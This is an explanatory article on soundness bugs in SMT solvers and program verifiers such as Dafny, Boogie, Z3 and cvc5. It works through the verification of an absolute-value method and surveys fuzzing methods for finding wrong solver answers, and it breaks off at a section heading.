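# Soundness bugs in SMT solvers and automated verifiers, and what they mean for AI-written code

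## How an automated verifier checks a program

An automated program verifier tries to prove, without running a program, that the program meets a written specification on every possible input. Tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought of or a machine happened to generate, so verifiers are attractive for code where even a rare mistake would be serious. Amazon Web Services, for example, used the verifier Dafny to develop a new authorization engine that provably behaves like the old one (Nezamabadi, Myreen and Tan, 2025, *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny*).

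The verifier translates the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to a second program, an SMT solver, which does most of the logical reasoning. Both tools are large, ordinary programs, and both have bugs. Many of these bugs are only a nuisance, making the tool crash or give up on a correct program. A soundness bug makes the tool give a definite but false answer, and in the worst case the tool reports an incorrect program as verified. Soundness bugs have become a more pressing concern now that AI agents write code for these tools and get the results back in a loop.

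### What an SMT solver does

SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories". An SMT solver takes a formula over values such as numbers, arrays and strings, and decides whether some choice of values makes it true. For example, "x is greater than 3 and less than 4" is true for x = 3.5 if x can be a real number, but no integer satisfies it. The "theories" are the rules for each kind of value, such as what an integer is or how an array behaves after a write.

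SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for the solvers' common input language, defines three answers. Sat means the solver has found a model, which is a set of values that makes the formula true. Unsat means it has established that no such values exist. Unknown means the search ended without a result, for example because the solver hit a time limit or its method is incomplete for that sort of problem.

A sat answer is much easier to check than an unsat answer. After a sat answer, the user can ask for the values and, at least if the formula contains no "for all", check them by substituting them into the formula. An unsat answer comes with no values to try. *SMT Solver Outputs*, a documentation page for cvc5, one of the two solvers that matter most here, calls unsat "a quite strong statement" because it rules out every possible interpretation of the symbols in the formula. Some solvers can print a proof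 of an unsat answer, but under the standard that option is off by default.

The usual design combines a SAT solver with theory modules. Shah, Jones and colleagues (2026) use it in their own small solver, described in *Sundance*. The SAT solver does not interpret numbers. It treats each elementary statement, such as "x < 0", as either true or false, and looks for an assignment of these values that fits the and/or/not structure of the formula. The theory modules then check whether the assignment is possible. If "x < 0" and "x > 5" are both set to true, the arithmetic module finds a conflict and returns a clause that forbids the combination. The SAT solver adds the clause and continues searching until either every module accepts an assignment (sat) or the accumulated clauses rule out every assignment (unsat). An unsat answer therefore depends on those clauses, and a single wrong one can forbid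 the values that would have satisfied the formula.

### From program to formula

Dafny is a programming language and the verifier for it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a verified program into three parts. The specification states what the program must guarantee. It consists mainly of preconditions, which a caller must establish before a call, and postconditions, which must hold when the call returns. The implementation is the code that runs. Proof annotations are hints the verifier needs to prove that the implementation meets the specification, especially loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of a loop.

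Ma and colleagues say that the bottleneck in practice is supplying annotations. AI agents now do much of this work by writing code and annotations, running the verifier, reading the errors and trying again. The DafnyBench benchmark consists of 782 human-written programs with their annotations removed. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best score on it rose from about 68% in the original study to about 89% for the strongest single model in a later re-run. In *AxDafny* (2026), Breen, Letson and colleagues got 725 of the 782 programs through the verifier with an agent that repairs its own failed attempts.

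Dafny first translates a program into Boogie, a small intermediate verification language. Microsoft's *Boogie* page also lists verifiers for C among the language's users. A tool, also called Boogie, then turns the translated program into verification conditions for the solver. These are formulas that are valid (true for all values of their variables) only if the program meets its specification.

*Formally Validating a Practical Verification Condition Generator (extended version)* (Parthasarathy, Müller and Summers, 2021) singles out three steps inside Boogie. Boogie first cuts every loop, using the loop's invariant to represent any number of iterations. It then removes assignments by replacing a variable that changes with several variables that never change, linked by equations. Finally, it computes a verification condition for each procedure from the resulting program. When one procedure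 calls another, Boogie uses the called procedure's specification rather than its body, to keep each proof small.

A solver looks for values that make a formula true, but the verifier must show that the condition is true for all values. The verifier therefore sends the solver the negation of the condition. If the condition has the form "p implies q", the solver gets "p and not q". Any values that satisfy this formula are a counterexample, a case in which the program violates its specification. An answer of "unsat" means that no counterexample exists, and the program passes. Boogie's default solver is Z3, which also comes from Microsoft.

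Other verifiers, such as Verus for Rust and the functional language F*, also send their formulas to an SMT solver. Viper is an intermediate language with its own verifiers, one of which translates Viper programs to Boogie. Tools for Go (Gobra), Rust (Prusti), Python (Nagini) and Java (VerCors) build on Viper. Parthasarathy, Dardinier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Trustworthy Automated Program Verifiers* that each of these tools is sound only if Viper's verifiers are.

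### A worked example: the absolute value

The beginner's guide from Dafny uses a method that computes the absolute value of an integer. In a slightly adapted form:

```
method AbsoluteValue(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures y >= 0
{
  if x < 0 { y := -x; } else { y := x; }
}
```

The "ensures" line is the postcondition that the result is at least 0 for every x. The method has no loop, so it needs no proof annotations.

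*Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language* (Gladshtein and Leino, 2026) sets out the rules for generating verification conditions in B3, a new intermediate language whose design draws on two decades of experience with Boogie. The rules are simple enough to apply by hand. The generator goes through the method and keeps a list of facts that hold at the current point. At an "if", it follows two paths, adding the test to the list on one and the negation of the test on the other. At an assignment, it creates a fresh name for the new value and adds an equation to the list. Wherever the program has to satisfy a property, the generator emits a formula stating that the facts on the list together imply the property.

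Here the list starts empty, because the method has no precondition. The first branch adds x < 0 and y1 = -x. The "else" branch adds the negation of x < 0 and the equation y2 = x. Both end at the postcondition, which gives

```
(x < 0        and  y1 = -x)  implies  y1 >= 0
(not (x < 0)  and  y2 = x)   implies  y2 >= 0
```

Boogie would put both paths into a single formula for the whole method, but the content is the same. Negating each line, and writing "not (x < 0)" as x >= 0, leaves two questions for the solver:

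```
x < 0   and  y1 = -x  and  y1 < 0
x >= 0  and  y2 = x   and  y2 < 0
```

In the first branch, y1 < 0 and y1 = -x give -x < 0, so x > 0, which contradicts x < 0. In the "else" branch, y2 < 0 and y2 = x give x < 0, which contradicts x >= 0. Neither formula has a solution, so the correct answer for both is unsat, and the verifier accepts the method for every integer without running it.

Now suppose that whoever wrote the method, human or AI, typed "x < -1" in place of "x < 0". The first branch is still fine, since the negative of a number below -1 is positive. The "else" branch now receives every x that is at least -1. Its query, in the solver's input language, is this (a semicolon starts a comment):

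```
(declare-const x Int)
(declare-const y2 Int)
(assert (not (< x (- 1))))  ; the test failed
(assert (= y2 x))           ; x came back unchanged
(assert (not (>= y2 0)))    ; the promise is broken
(check-sat)
```

The values x = -1 and y2 = -1 satisfy all three assertions. The first holds because -1 is not less than -1, the second because the two values are equal, and the third because -1 is negative. The formula is therefore satisfiable, and a correct solver returns sat. Dafny then reports that it could not prove the postcondition and does not compile the program. The only integer solution is x = -1, so the method violates its postcondition on that input alone, and tests with 5, 0 and -5 would miss the bug.

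If a bug makes the solver return unsat for this query, Dafny has no counterexample to report, so it accepts the method as verified and compiles it. A caller who passes in -1 then gets -1 back. An unsat result for a formula that has a solution is called a wrong unsat. The opposite error, a wrong sat on the original method, would make Dafny reject correct code, which wastes the programmer's time but doesn't let incorrect code through.

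Real queries are far bigger than this one, partly because of loops. Shah and colleagues give a Verus function that goes through a list of integers and keeps an upper bound on the elements seen so far. The postcondition is that the final bound is at least as large as every element in the list. Verus cannot prove this unaided, so the programmer adds an invariant that, at the start of each pass, the bound is at least as large as every element already seen. Verus must then show that the invariant holds on entry to the loop, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends. Each of these becomes a separate query.

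To check that a pass preserves the invariant, Verus asserts that the invariant holds before pass i and fails after it. Failure would mean that some element, at a position j no later than i, exceeds the new bound. If j is earlier than i, the old invariant already covers that element, and the new bound is no smaller than the old one. If j equals i, the loop body has just ensured that the new bound is at least as large as that element. Both cases contradict the assumed failure, so the right answer is again unsat. A person can follow this argument in a minute, but the solver needs a case split, integer arithmetic, reasoning about equality and the right instance of a "for all" statement, each handled by a different part of its code. The simplified query that Shah and colleagues print has 27 lines. The original has about 6,000, because Verus includes a long preamble of axioms about vectors and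 other standard constructs.

### What has to be right

A "verified" verdict reliably indicates how the program will behave only if five layers are correct: the specification, the translation into formulas, the solver, the compiler and the runtime environment. The absolute-value method can fail at any of them, and the wrong unsat above was a solver failure.

The specification in the example is weak. According to Dafny's guide, a method whose whole body is "y := 0" satisfies it, so any correct verifier will accept that method. The specification is also of little use to callers. After a call with x = 3, Dafny cannot prove that the result is 3, because it reasons about the call from the postcondition alone. To fully determine the result, the postcondition would also have to require that y equal x or -x.

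A faulty translation can be as harmful as a faulty solver. Boogie programs contain "assume" statements, which exclude some executions from consideration, and Boogie adds more of them in its own translation steps. Parthasarathy and colleagues note in their 2021 paper that a mistake in these steps can mask errors in the program. For example, if a bug in the translation added the assumption that x is not -1, the method with the wrong test would pass even with a perfect solver. The solver would correctly report unsat because the formula it received had no solution, but that formula would not correctly represent the program.

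A Dafny proof is about the source code, but the computer runs the compiled program, so the guarantee also depends on the compiler. The compiler usually translates Dafny programs into C# or another mainstream language. *A Toolkit for Automated Testing of Dafny*, by Fedchin, Dean and colleagues, explains that the compiler maps Dafny's integers, which have no largest or smallest value, to a C# type that is also unbounded. If it used 32-bit integers instead, negating the smallest one would overflow, and an absolute-value function could return a negative number even though the proof was still valid. The runtime environment includes the hardware and external libraries, and nobody has verified those libraries against the specifications that the Dafny code assumes for them. Nobody has proved the standard Dafny compiler or verifier correct either, and Nezamabadi and colleagues note that earlier work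 found soundness bugs in both.

All the software that must be correct for a "verified" verdict to be true makes up the trusted base. Published counts exist for several parts of it:

| Component | Lines of code | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Viper-to-Boogie translation | 8,500 | Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024 |
| Dafny-to-Boogie translation | 17,200 | Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024 |
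| Boogie verifier | over 30,000 | Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2021 |
| cvc5 | 358,294 | Shah and colleagues, 2026 |
| Z3 | 519,367 | Shah and colleagues, 2026 |

Shah and colleagues leave out blank lines, comments and tests. The other counts may follow different rules, so the ratios are rough, but the solver is the biggest item by a wide margin and has been for some time. In *Murxla*, the solver developers Niemetz, Preiner and Barrett (2022) gave about 500,000 lines for Z3 and 300,000 for cvc5. Size somewhat overstates the exposure to solver bugs, because verifiers use only a narrow fragment of what these solvers offer, and a good part of Z3 plays no role in a typical Dafny proof. Even so, a human reviewer reads far less, since Ma and colleagues put the median specification in DafnyBench at 16 lines.

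Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle rely instead on a small kernel that checks every step of an explicit proof, which a person or a program constructs. The search for the proof can use any method, including an SMT solver or a language model, because the kernel rejects a bad proof wherever it came from. Constructing these proofs takes more work. Leino's 2010 paper on the Dafny language, *Dafny*, presented SMT automation as a way to reduce the work that full verification had required with pen and paper or a proof assistant. AI agents now attempt that work too, and *Vero* (2026) evaluates the coding agents Codex and Claude Code on writing software together with its proofs in Lean. The trusted base still includes more than the kernel. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), a project that uses Isabelle to build verified checkers for solver results, counts the Isabelle kernel, the system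 that runs it, the code generator and the input parsers as trusted, but not Z3 for any query that comes with a certificate.

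## Unsound answers, incomplete answers and crashes

A wrong unsat is the most important failure for users of a verifier, but most of the solver bugs that testers report are of other kinds. A solver can also reject a correct program, return the right answer with the wrong values, give up, crash or run for too long. Papers often count several of these together, so a bug count means little until the reader knows which kinds it includes.

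### What can go wrong

Winterer's doctoral thesis, *Solidifying Modern SMT Solvers* (2024), defines most of these failures by comparing the solver's answer with the right one. Winterer calls a wrong unsat a refutation soundness bug and a wrong sat a solution soundness bug. The thesis draws on five years of testing Z3, cvc5 and cvc5's predecessor, CVC4.

An invalid model is a milder error, in which the solver correctly returns sat but supplies values that do not satisfy the formula. For "x > 3 and x < 5" over the integers, x = 7 is an invalid model, since only x = 4 works. A user who substitutes the values into the formula cannot tell this error from a wrong sat, because the values fail in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the formula has any solution. The check itself can also be wrong. *Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) describes a cvc5 bug in which the solver rejected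 a valid model.

The remaining failures don't produce a false answer. In a crash, the solver stops abnormally because it accessed memory it should not have or an internal check failed. When the failure is incompleteness, the solver returns "unknown". In a slowdown or hang, it misses a time limit that users would expect it to meet. Not every "unknown" or timeout is a bug, because for some theories that solvers support, no algorithm can decide every formula.

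The effect of a solver failure depends on the tool that sent the query. A verifier needs the answer unsat, while a test generator such as KLEE usually needs sat. The test generator follows a path through a program, collects the conditions under which execution takes that path, and queries the solver for values that satisfy them, which become a test input. For the first branch of the absolute-value method, the condition is x < 0, and the solver might return x = -7.

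| True status of the formula | Solver's answer | Failure | Effect on a program verifier | Effect on a test generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | unsat | Wrong unsat | Can accept a wrong program | Skips a path that real inputs can take, and misses any bug on it |
| Unsatisfiable | sat | Wrong sat | Rejects a correct program | Tries to build an input for a path that no input can take |
| Satisfiable | sat, with values that do not fit | Invalid model | Rightly reports a failed proof, with a misleading counterexample | Produces an input that may miss the intended path |
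| Satisfiable | unknown, timeout or crash | Incompleteness, slowdown or crash | Rightly withholds approval, with little explanation | Has no input for a path that real inputs can take |
| Unsatisfiable | unknown, timeout or crash | Incompleteness, slowdown or crash | Rejects a correct program | Cannot rule out a path that no input can take |

### Why the direction of the error matters

Only the problem in the first row of the table can lead a verifier to mark a wrong program as verified, because the verifier accepts a program only if the solver returns unsat for every query. When a program is wrong, the solver often returns unknown rather than sat because it cannot confirm a model against thousands of lines of "for all" axioms. The verifier rejects the program in either case.

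Even a wrong unsat can be harmless. Sometimes a query is satisfiable only because the programmer's loop invariant is too weak, and the counterexample describes a state the real loop never reaches. If the solver wrongly answers unsat, the verifier accepts a correct program without a valid proof. A wrong unsat does harm when the query is satisfiable because of a real fault in the program and no other query catches that fault.

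A wrong unsat is also harder to notice, because it comes with no values to check. *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one of two reasons for singling out wrong unsats. The error is even harder to notice because few people investigate when a verifier accepts a method, though a programmer who is sure the method is correct will investigate a rejection.

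Reports of wrong sat still matter, because a single defect can produce wrong answers in both directions. Suppose a solver mistakenly replaces "x >= 0" with "x > 0" when it simplifies formulas. The integer formula "x >= 0 and x < 1" has the solution x = 0, but the altered version has none, so the solver returns a wrong unsat. The formula "not (x >= 0) and x = 0" has no solution, but x = 0 satisfies the altered version, so the solver returns a wrong sat. Winterer notes that soundness bugs in practice are often triggered by formulas of both kinds. A developer who fixes a reported wrong sat may therefore also remove an unnoticed source of wrong unsats.

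### How papers count soundness bugs

Mansur and colleagues sort solver failures into four classes: wrong unsat, wrong sat, unknown where an answer was possible, and crash. They call only wrong unsats "critical", and they report 29 of them. Their testing tool, STORM, generates only formulas that are satisfiable by construction, so any unsat answer is wrong and a wrong sat cannot occur.

Sun and colleagues count a soundness bug whenever two solvers give opposite answers to the same formula. One of the solvers must be wrong, but the error could be a wrong unsat or a wrong sat. To find out which, they evaluate the formula with the values from the solver that returned sat. If those values satisfy the formula, the other solver's unsat is wrong. Their results nevertheless list soundness bugs in a single row, without separating wrong unsats from wrong sats. Their definition also misses any formula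 on which both solvers make the same mistake.

Winterer ranks wrong unsat as the most serious failure, followed by wrong sat, invalid models and crashes, because a wrong unsat gives false assurance about the software being checked. However, the headline total of 483 soundness bugs includes both wrong unsat and wrong sat answers, so it is not directly comparable with STORM's 29 and does not show how many of the bugs could have made a verifier accept a wrong program.

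### Cases that strain the definitions

An unsound answer under a non-default option is still a soundness bug, provided that the option changes only how the solver searches and not what the formula means. Of Winterer's 483 soundness bugs, 286 were in the solvers' default modes and 197 were not. Those 197 matter even though most people never change the settings, because verifiers do. When Shah and colleagues compared solvers on queries from Verus, Dafny and F*, they ran Z3 with the options that each verifier passes to it. They report that both Z3 and cvc5 do worse on such queries in their default configurations. Whether a bug appears in default mode is therefore a poor guide to whether a Dafny user will meet it, though it is a fair guide for somebody who runs the solver directly.

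Automatic tuning can take a solver further from its defaults. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) reports 6,661 runs in which a solver produced a wrong model while an agent was trying settings. The failures clustered around a few combinations of options. The test harness checked the models and so rejected those settings, but that check could not have exposed a wrong unsat, because an unsat answer comes with no model.

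Contradictory axioms are harder to classify. Suppose a verifier sends a preamble with each query, and one axiom in it implies that every list has a length of at least 0, while another implies that some particular list has length -1. No values can satisfy both, so the query has no solution whatever the program does. The verifier would accept the faulty absolute-value method and, in principle, any other program. The solver is right to return unsat, and a checker would find no error in its proof. The soundness bug is in the verifier, which supplied false premises.

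Such a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time. A "for all" axiom has infinitely many instances, so a solver applies it only to particular terms that turn up in the query, and most programs may never lead the solver to use the two contradictory instances together. A developer can look for contradictions by sending the axioms to the solver on their own, but this reverses the roles of the two errors, because unsat now reveals a contradiction and a wrong sat would hide it.

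Something similar can happen inside a solver. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* reports that an SMT solver produced valid proofs that refuted a different problem from the one it was given. The solver was at fault even though each proof step was correct, so a user who checks the steps also has to check that the proof starts from the right formula.

A compiler can mistranslate a verified program even when the solver and the verifier have both answered correctly. This is an ordinary compiler bug, but Nezamabadi and colleagues use the term "soundness bug" for compilers too, which makes sense from the user's perspective because the guarantee fails in the same way. The *Zero-Trust* project tries to trust no component by default, but it still lists the Rust compiler as trusted software.

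### When the solver returns unknown on an easy formula

A solver sometimes returns unknown on a formula that a person can settle at a glance. Winterer describes a case in which Z3 could not settle a formula with a single short assertion about squares of integers, even with the relevant search limit raised to a million rounds. Returning unknown is not unsound, because it gives no answer that could be wrong. Whether it is a bug depends on what users are entitled to expect.

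Mansur and colleagues count an "unknown" result as a bug only if the formula belongs to a decidable fragment, a class of formulas for which some algorithm always reaches an answer. This rule is clear, but it leaves out easy formulas in undecidable theories, such as arithmetic that multiplies integer variables together. Users still expect solvers to answer the simple questions in these theories, even though no solver can answer all of them.

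Bringolf, Winterer and Su proposed a different test in their 2022 study *Finding and Understanding Incompleteness Bugs in SMT Solvers*, which Winterer presents in a chapter of the thesis. They compared a solver's result with the results of its earlier versions or with its own results on related formulas. In a regression incompleteness, an earlier version solved the formula but the current version returns unknown. In an implication incompleteness, the solver solves one formula but returns unknown on a second whose answer follows from the first. For example, if "x = 3" has a solution, "x >= 3" must have one too, because any value that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Similarly, if a formula is unsat, adding a condition cannot give it a solution, so the new formula must also be unsat.

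Their tool, Janus, starts from a formula known to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable and changes it in small random steps that preserve that status. It loosens satisfiable formulas and tightens unsatisfiable ones. Each step is not guaranteed to make the formula easier to solve, but in a trial on 1,000 arithmetic formulas, both Z3 and cvc5 became faster on average as the steps accumulated. An "unknown" answer partway through is therefore suspicious, and the last step before it is a clue to the cause.

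Between June and August 2021 Janus generated 106 million formulas, and about 760,000 of them produced an unknown. Most were duplicates. The researchers selected 426 by hand and reported 31 to the developers, who confirmed 26 as bugs and had fixed 20 by the time of writing:

| | Z3 | cvc5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 13 | 18 | 31 |
| Confirmed | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Confirmed: regression | 7 | 12 | 19 |
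| Confirmed: implication | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Fixed | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Rejected | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The causes were often mundane. The failure on the formula about squares came from an uninitialised variable in Z3's code. In a cvc5 case, a developer explained that newer simplification rules were taking precedence over older ones, so the solver no longer simplified some formulas as much as it used to. That bug had gone unnoticed for about a year. Z3's main developer considered the behaviour in two of the five rejected reports to be an acceptable limit of the solver.

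These figures do not show how common each type is. Winterer says that regressions outnumber implication bugs because they were quicker to reduce to a form worth reporting, and selecting 31 reports from 760,000 unknowns took a good deal of judgement. The definition of a regression also does not require the older version's answer to have been correct. If developers remove an unsound simplification rule, a formula that the old version got wrong may become unknown, which counts as a regression even though it is an improvement for anyone relying on the solver.

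### Brittleness

A verifier is brittle if its proofs fail after changes that do not alter the program's meaning. Shah and colleagues give the example of a proof that stops working because the programmer renamed a variable. Brittleness is also called instability or the butterfly effect. It arises because solvers use rules of thumb to choose where to search, and a trivial difference in the input can make the search much less productive.

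Brittleness resembles an implication incompleteness in that a small change to a formula defeats the solver, but with brittleness the changed formula is equivalent to the original, not looser or tighter. Unlike an ordinary slowdown, brittleness can't be observed in a single query. It shows only when a solver handles some equivalent versions of a query well and others badly. If the solver answered sat for one version and unsat for another, that would be a soundness bug.

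In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the order of the assertions in SMT queries, which cannot change the queries' meaning, and timed Z3 and cvc5 on 60,000 of the variants. They called a query unstable if the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as the average, with 95% confidence. If some variants timed out, they instead called the query unstable when the solver finished a substantial share of the variants but not nearly all. Between 0% and 9% of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source of the queries. Among hard queries, the share reached 29% for Z3 on queries from bounded model checking, which looks for errors within a limited number of program steps.

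Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is arbitrary. They took their queries from bounded model checking, test generation and a solver competition, so the percentages may not hold for Dafny. More generally, among queries the solvers always finished, the slower ones tended to vary more in relative terms. This fits the experience of people who verify large programs, who find that the hardest proofs are the ones that break.

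Programmers deal with brittleness largely by rewording their queries. Shah and colleagues observe that a developer whose query Z3 cannot solve will rewrite it before committing the project. If the solver is sound, the developer loses only time, because an unsat answer is a proof no matter how many earlier versions failed.

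## How a fuzzer knows that a solver's answer is wrong

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. For an SMT solver, the inputs are formulas, which are easy to generate. But a randomly generated formula has no known answer, and the obvious way to get one is to run an SMT solver, which is the program being tested. Testers call this the test oracle problem, where an oracle is any way of knowing the correct output. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, considers this problem the intellectual link between fuzzing and formal verification, because solving it takes careful reasoning about what the inputs mean.

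Some failures, such as crashes, need no oracle because they are bugs whatever the formula was. A sat answer comes with values that can be checked against the formula, and both Z3 and cvc5 have an option to run this check themselves. To show that an unsat answer is wrong, the tester must know from another source that the formula has a solution, and most published methods are ways of getting that knowledge.

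Solver developers long ago ran their programs on the large collections of formulas with known answers. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) took most of their formulas from the largest collection, the SMT-LIB benchmarks, and very rarely found one that triggered a bug unaltered. Fuzzers therefore make new formulas by altering these existing ones, called seeds, but most alterations can also change the answer.

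### Comparing two solvers

Solver fuzzing goes back to FuzzSMT, which Brummayer and Biere presented in 2009. It generated formulas from a grammar, a set of rules for building well-formed expressions, and covered arrays and bit-vectors (numbers of fixed width, as in computer hardware). Mansur and colleagues explain that it mainly found crashes, since nobody knew the right answers to its formulas. To catch a wrong answer, a tester had to use differential testing, which means giving the same formula to several solvers and looking for a disagreement.

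Differential testing requires no knowledge of the formula, so the fuzzer can change a seed in any way that leaves it well formed. However, it misses errors that both solvers share. Z3 and cvc5 are less likely to share errors because separate teams develop them, but those teams work from the same standard and read the same research. Comparing the two programs can't reveal how many errors they share.

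Differential testing also needs two solvers that accept the formula, so Kim, So and Oh object in *DIVER* that it cannot reach features that only one solver has. Both solvers must also give a definite answer. If one times out, the comparison cannot show whether the other's answer is wrong. Sun and colleagues allow ten seconds per formula, in line with earlier studies, so they miss errors that appear only after a longer search.

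### Formulas built around a known solution

A tester can avoid needing a second solver's answer by choosing the solution first and building the formula around it. STORM, a tool by Mansur and colleagues, takes a seed formula, assigns a value to every variable, and breaks the formula into its component statements. It works out whether each component is true or false under those values, then combines components at random with "and" and "not", tracking whether each combination is true. Finally, it asserts some of the combinations, negating any that are false.

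Suppose the values are x = 1 and y = 2, and the seed contains the components x > 0, which is true, and y > 5, which is false. Their combination "x > 0 and y > 5" is false, so STORM would assert its negation:

```
x > 0
not (x > 0 and y > 5)
```

Both lines hold at x = 1 and y = 2. The same values satisfy every component STORM adds, so a solver that returns unsat is wrong. The seed does not need a solution, because STORM uses only fragments of it. STORM gets the values from a solver other than the one under test. If the seed's assertions have no solution, STORM asks that solver for values that satisfy their negation.

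STORM rearranges the elementary statements in its seed formulas but doesn't change them. Given "x > 0" and "y > 5", it will never produce "x + y > 5", so it misses any bug that depends on a term missing from the seeds. Mansur and colleagues consider this restriction an advantage because it keeps the formulas realistic. They report that a Z3 developer mistook one for the output of a tool he had written for his PhD. The arrangement of a formula can also affect whether a bug appears. In one of their cases, a shorter, logically equivalent formula did not trigger the bug.

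Diver, a tool by Kim and colleagues, also relies on a known solution but allows almost any change to the formula. It starts with a seed formula and a solution to it, replaces part of the formula with a random expression, and checks whether the old solution still works. If it does, the new formula must be satisfiable, and Diver gives it to the solver. Otherwise, Diver discards the new formula because it may have no solution.

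Kim and colleagues illustrate this with the seed "0 <= y and x = 2 + y" and the solution x = 3, y = 1. Diver might replace the first y with (y - 1) / x. This term equals 0 at the old solution, so "0 <= (y - 1) / x" is true and Diver can use the new formula, which contains a division that the seed lacked.

Most random replacements would break the old solution, so Diver first calculates which values each part of the seed can take without breaking it. In the example, the first y can be replaced by anything whose value is at least 0, but the replacement for the second y must equal exactly 1, or the equation fails. Diver therefore selects the first with a probability of 0.2854 and the second with 0.0003. It also adds the usable formulas to its pool of seeds, so changes accumulate.

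This method catches wrong unsats and invalid models, but like STORM it has no unsatisfiable formulas, so it cannot catch a wrong sat. The version Kim and colleagues tested handles only arithmetic and strings. They ran five earlier fuzzers on the seeds from which Diver had found 25 new bugs, and the five together found 7. The comparison favours Diver because Diver had already found these bugs, but it is still good evidence that the tools generate different formulas.

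### Semantic fusion

*Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion* (Winterer, Zhang and Su, 2020) describes a way to generate both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas whose status is known in advance. Its tool, YinYang, takes two seed formulas, either both satisfiable or both unsatisfiable, and joins them through a new variable so that the result has the same status. YinYang needs only the status of each seed, not its solution.

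Take the integer seeds x > 0 and y < 5. Both are satisfiable, for example by x = 1 and y = 2. YinYang introduces a variable z and a relation between the three, such as z = x + y. Rearranging the relation gives x = z - y and y = z - x. The tool then replaces randomly chosen occurrences of x with z - y, and of y with z - x, and joins the two seeds with "and". If it replaces both variables here, the result is

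```
(z - y > 0)  and  (z - x < 5)
```

Keeping x = 1 and y = 2 and setting z = 3 satisfies the fused formula. Then z - y is 1, the value of x, and z - x is 2, the value of y, so both statements are still true. The same argument works for any two satisfiable seeds that share no variables, because calculating z from a solution to each seed gives every inserted term the value of the variable it replaced. A solver that returns unsat for the fused formula is therefore wrong. Fusion also makes the formula harder to solve, because the solver can no longer treat the two seeds as separate problems.

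The fused formula also has solutions that the seeds do not. For example, x = 0, y = 0 and z = 1 satisfy it, even though they make x > 0 false. These extra solutions don't affect the test, because unsat is wrong if the formula has any solution.

When the fuzzer YinYang combines two unsatisfiable seed formulas, the result must also be unsatisfiable, so that a solver that answers "sat" is wrong. Replacing variables can introduce solutions. The seed "x > 0 and x < 0" is contradictory, but replacing only the second x with z - y gives "x > 0 and z - y < 0", which x = 1, y = 1, z = 0 satisfies. YinYang therefore adds the condition z = x + y, which forces z - y to equal x and restores the contradiction. It also joins the seeds with "or" instead of "and", so that the solver has to refute both.

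YinYang can also use relations other than addition. With multiplication, x is recovered as z / y, which can turn a formula with simple arithmetic into one that multiplies or divides variables. SMT-LIB allows a division by zero to have any value, so z / y may differ from x when y is 0. In an example with unsatisfiable seeds, Winterer, Zhang and Su prevent this by adding the conditions x = z / y and y = z / x. For strings, z can be x followed by y. If x is "net" and y is "work", then z is "network", and x is recovered as its first three letters.

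For one Z3 bug, Winterer, Zhang and Su checked whether fusion was necessary to trigger it. Neither seed triggered the bug alone, and simply joining the two with "and" or "or" didn't trigger it either.

Donaldson uses semantic fusion as an example of metamorphic testing, in which the tester compares the outputs for related inputs and does not need to know the right output for any one of them. He tested compilers for graphics programs the same way. No single image counts as correct for these programs, so he checked that a program and a rewritten version with the same meaning produced matching images. Janus, the tool for finding incompleteness, also uses metamorphic testing.

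Donaldson regards the claim that a certain change preserves meaning as a small theorem about the language. If the theorem is false, the fuzzer will raise false alarms. Such theorems also limit which formulas the fuzzer can generate. Kim and colleagues criticize all the earlier tools with built-in answers, including YinYang and STORM, for this limit, because a tool misses a bug if none of the formulas that trigger it fit the tool's fixed rules.

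### Comparing a solver with itself

When only one solver supports a feature, Sun and colleagues compare different versions of that solver. This finds errors that appeared or disappeared between versions, but it misses errors present in all of them, because every version gives the same wrong answer.

A fuzzer can also compare a single version of a solver under different settings. *Fuzzing SMT Solvers via Two-Dimensional Input Space Exploration* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports 574 options in Z3 and 457 in CVC4. Their tool, Falcon, generates a formula from a grammar, solves it, changes some options and solves it again. If one answer is sat and the other is unsat, the solver is wrong under at least one of the configurations.

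Most options have no effect on a given formula. For example, an option for string problems does nothing when the formula is about numbers. Falcon therefore first determines which options affect which operations. It generates formulas that use only four kinds of operation, changes one option at a time, and records whether the answer, the running time or the executed code changes. Running times vary by chance, so Falcon runs each formula 20 times per setting and applies a statistical test.

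When testing the solver, Falcon varies only the options relevant to the formula. It keeps the settings that run the most code, combines them and tests again. The method needs no second solver, so it can test features that no other solver has. It cannot detect an error in code that runs the same way under every setting.

Abbasi and Darulova (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers*, compare a solver with itself to find slowdowns rather than wrong answers. The oracle problem is worse for speed, because nobody can say how long a solver should take on a given formula. Comparing it with a second solver helps little, because the second may be faster for reasons unrelated to any fault in the first.

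GINGER simplifies a query about floating-point numbers (the usual computer approximation of real numbers) and checks whether the same solver takes longer on the simpler version. It has 51 rules, such as replacing the negation of plus infinity with minus infinity, but applies at most two to a query, because heavier simplification would make everything faster and hide the slowdowns. It runs the solver five times on each version and counts only statistically significant differences.

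All four solvers that Abbasi and Darulova tested were slower on some of the simplified queries, and Z3 took up to 33 times as long. This shows that the solvers are brittle, because simplifying a query should make it easier to solve. Abbasi and Darulova used SMT solvers to verify the simplification rules, which is slightly circular, though a single rule is a much smaller problem than a query from a real program.

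### Producing formulas that reach the bugs

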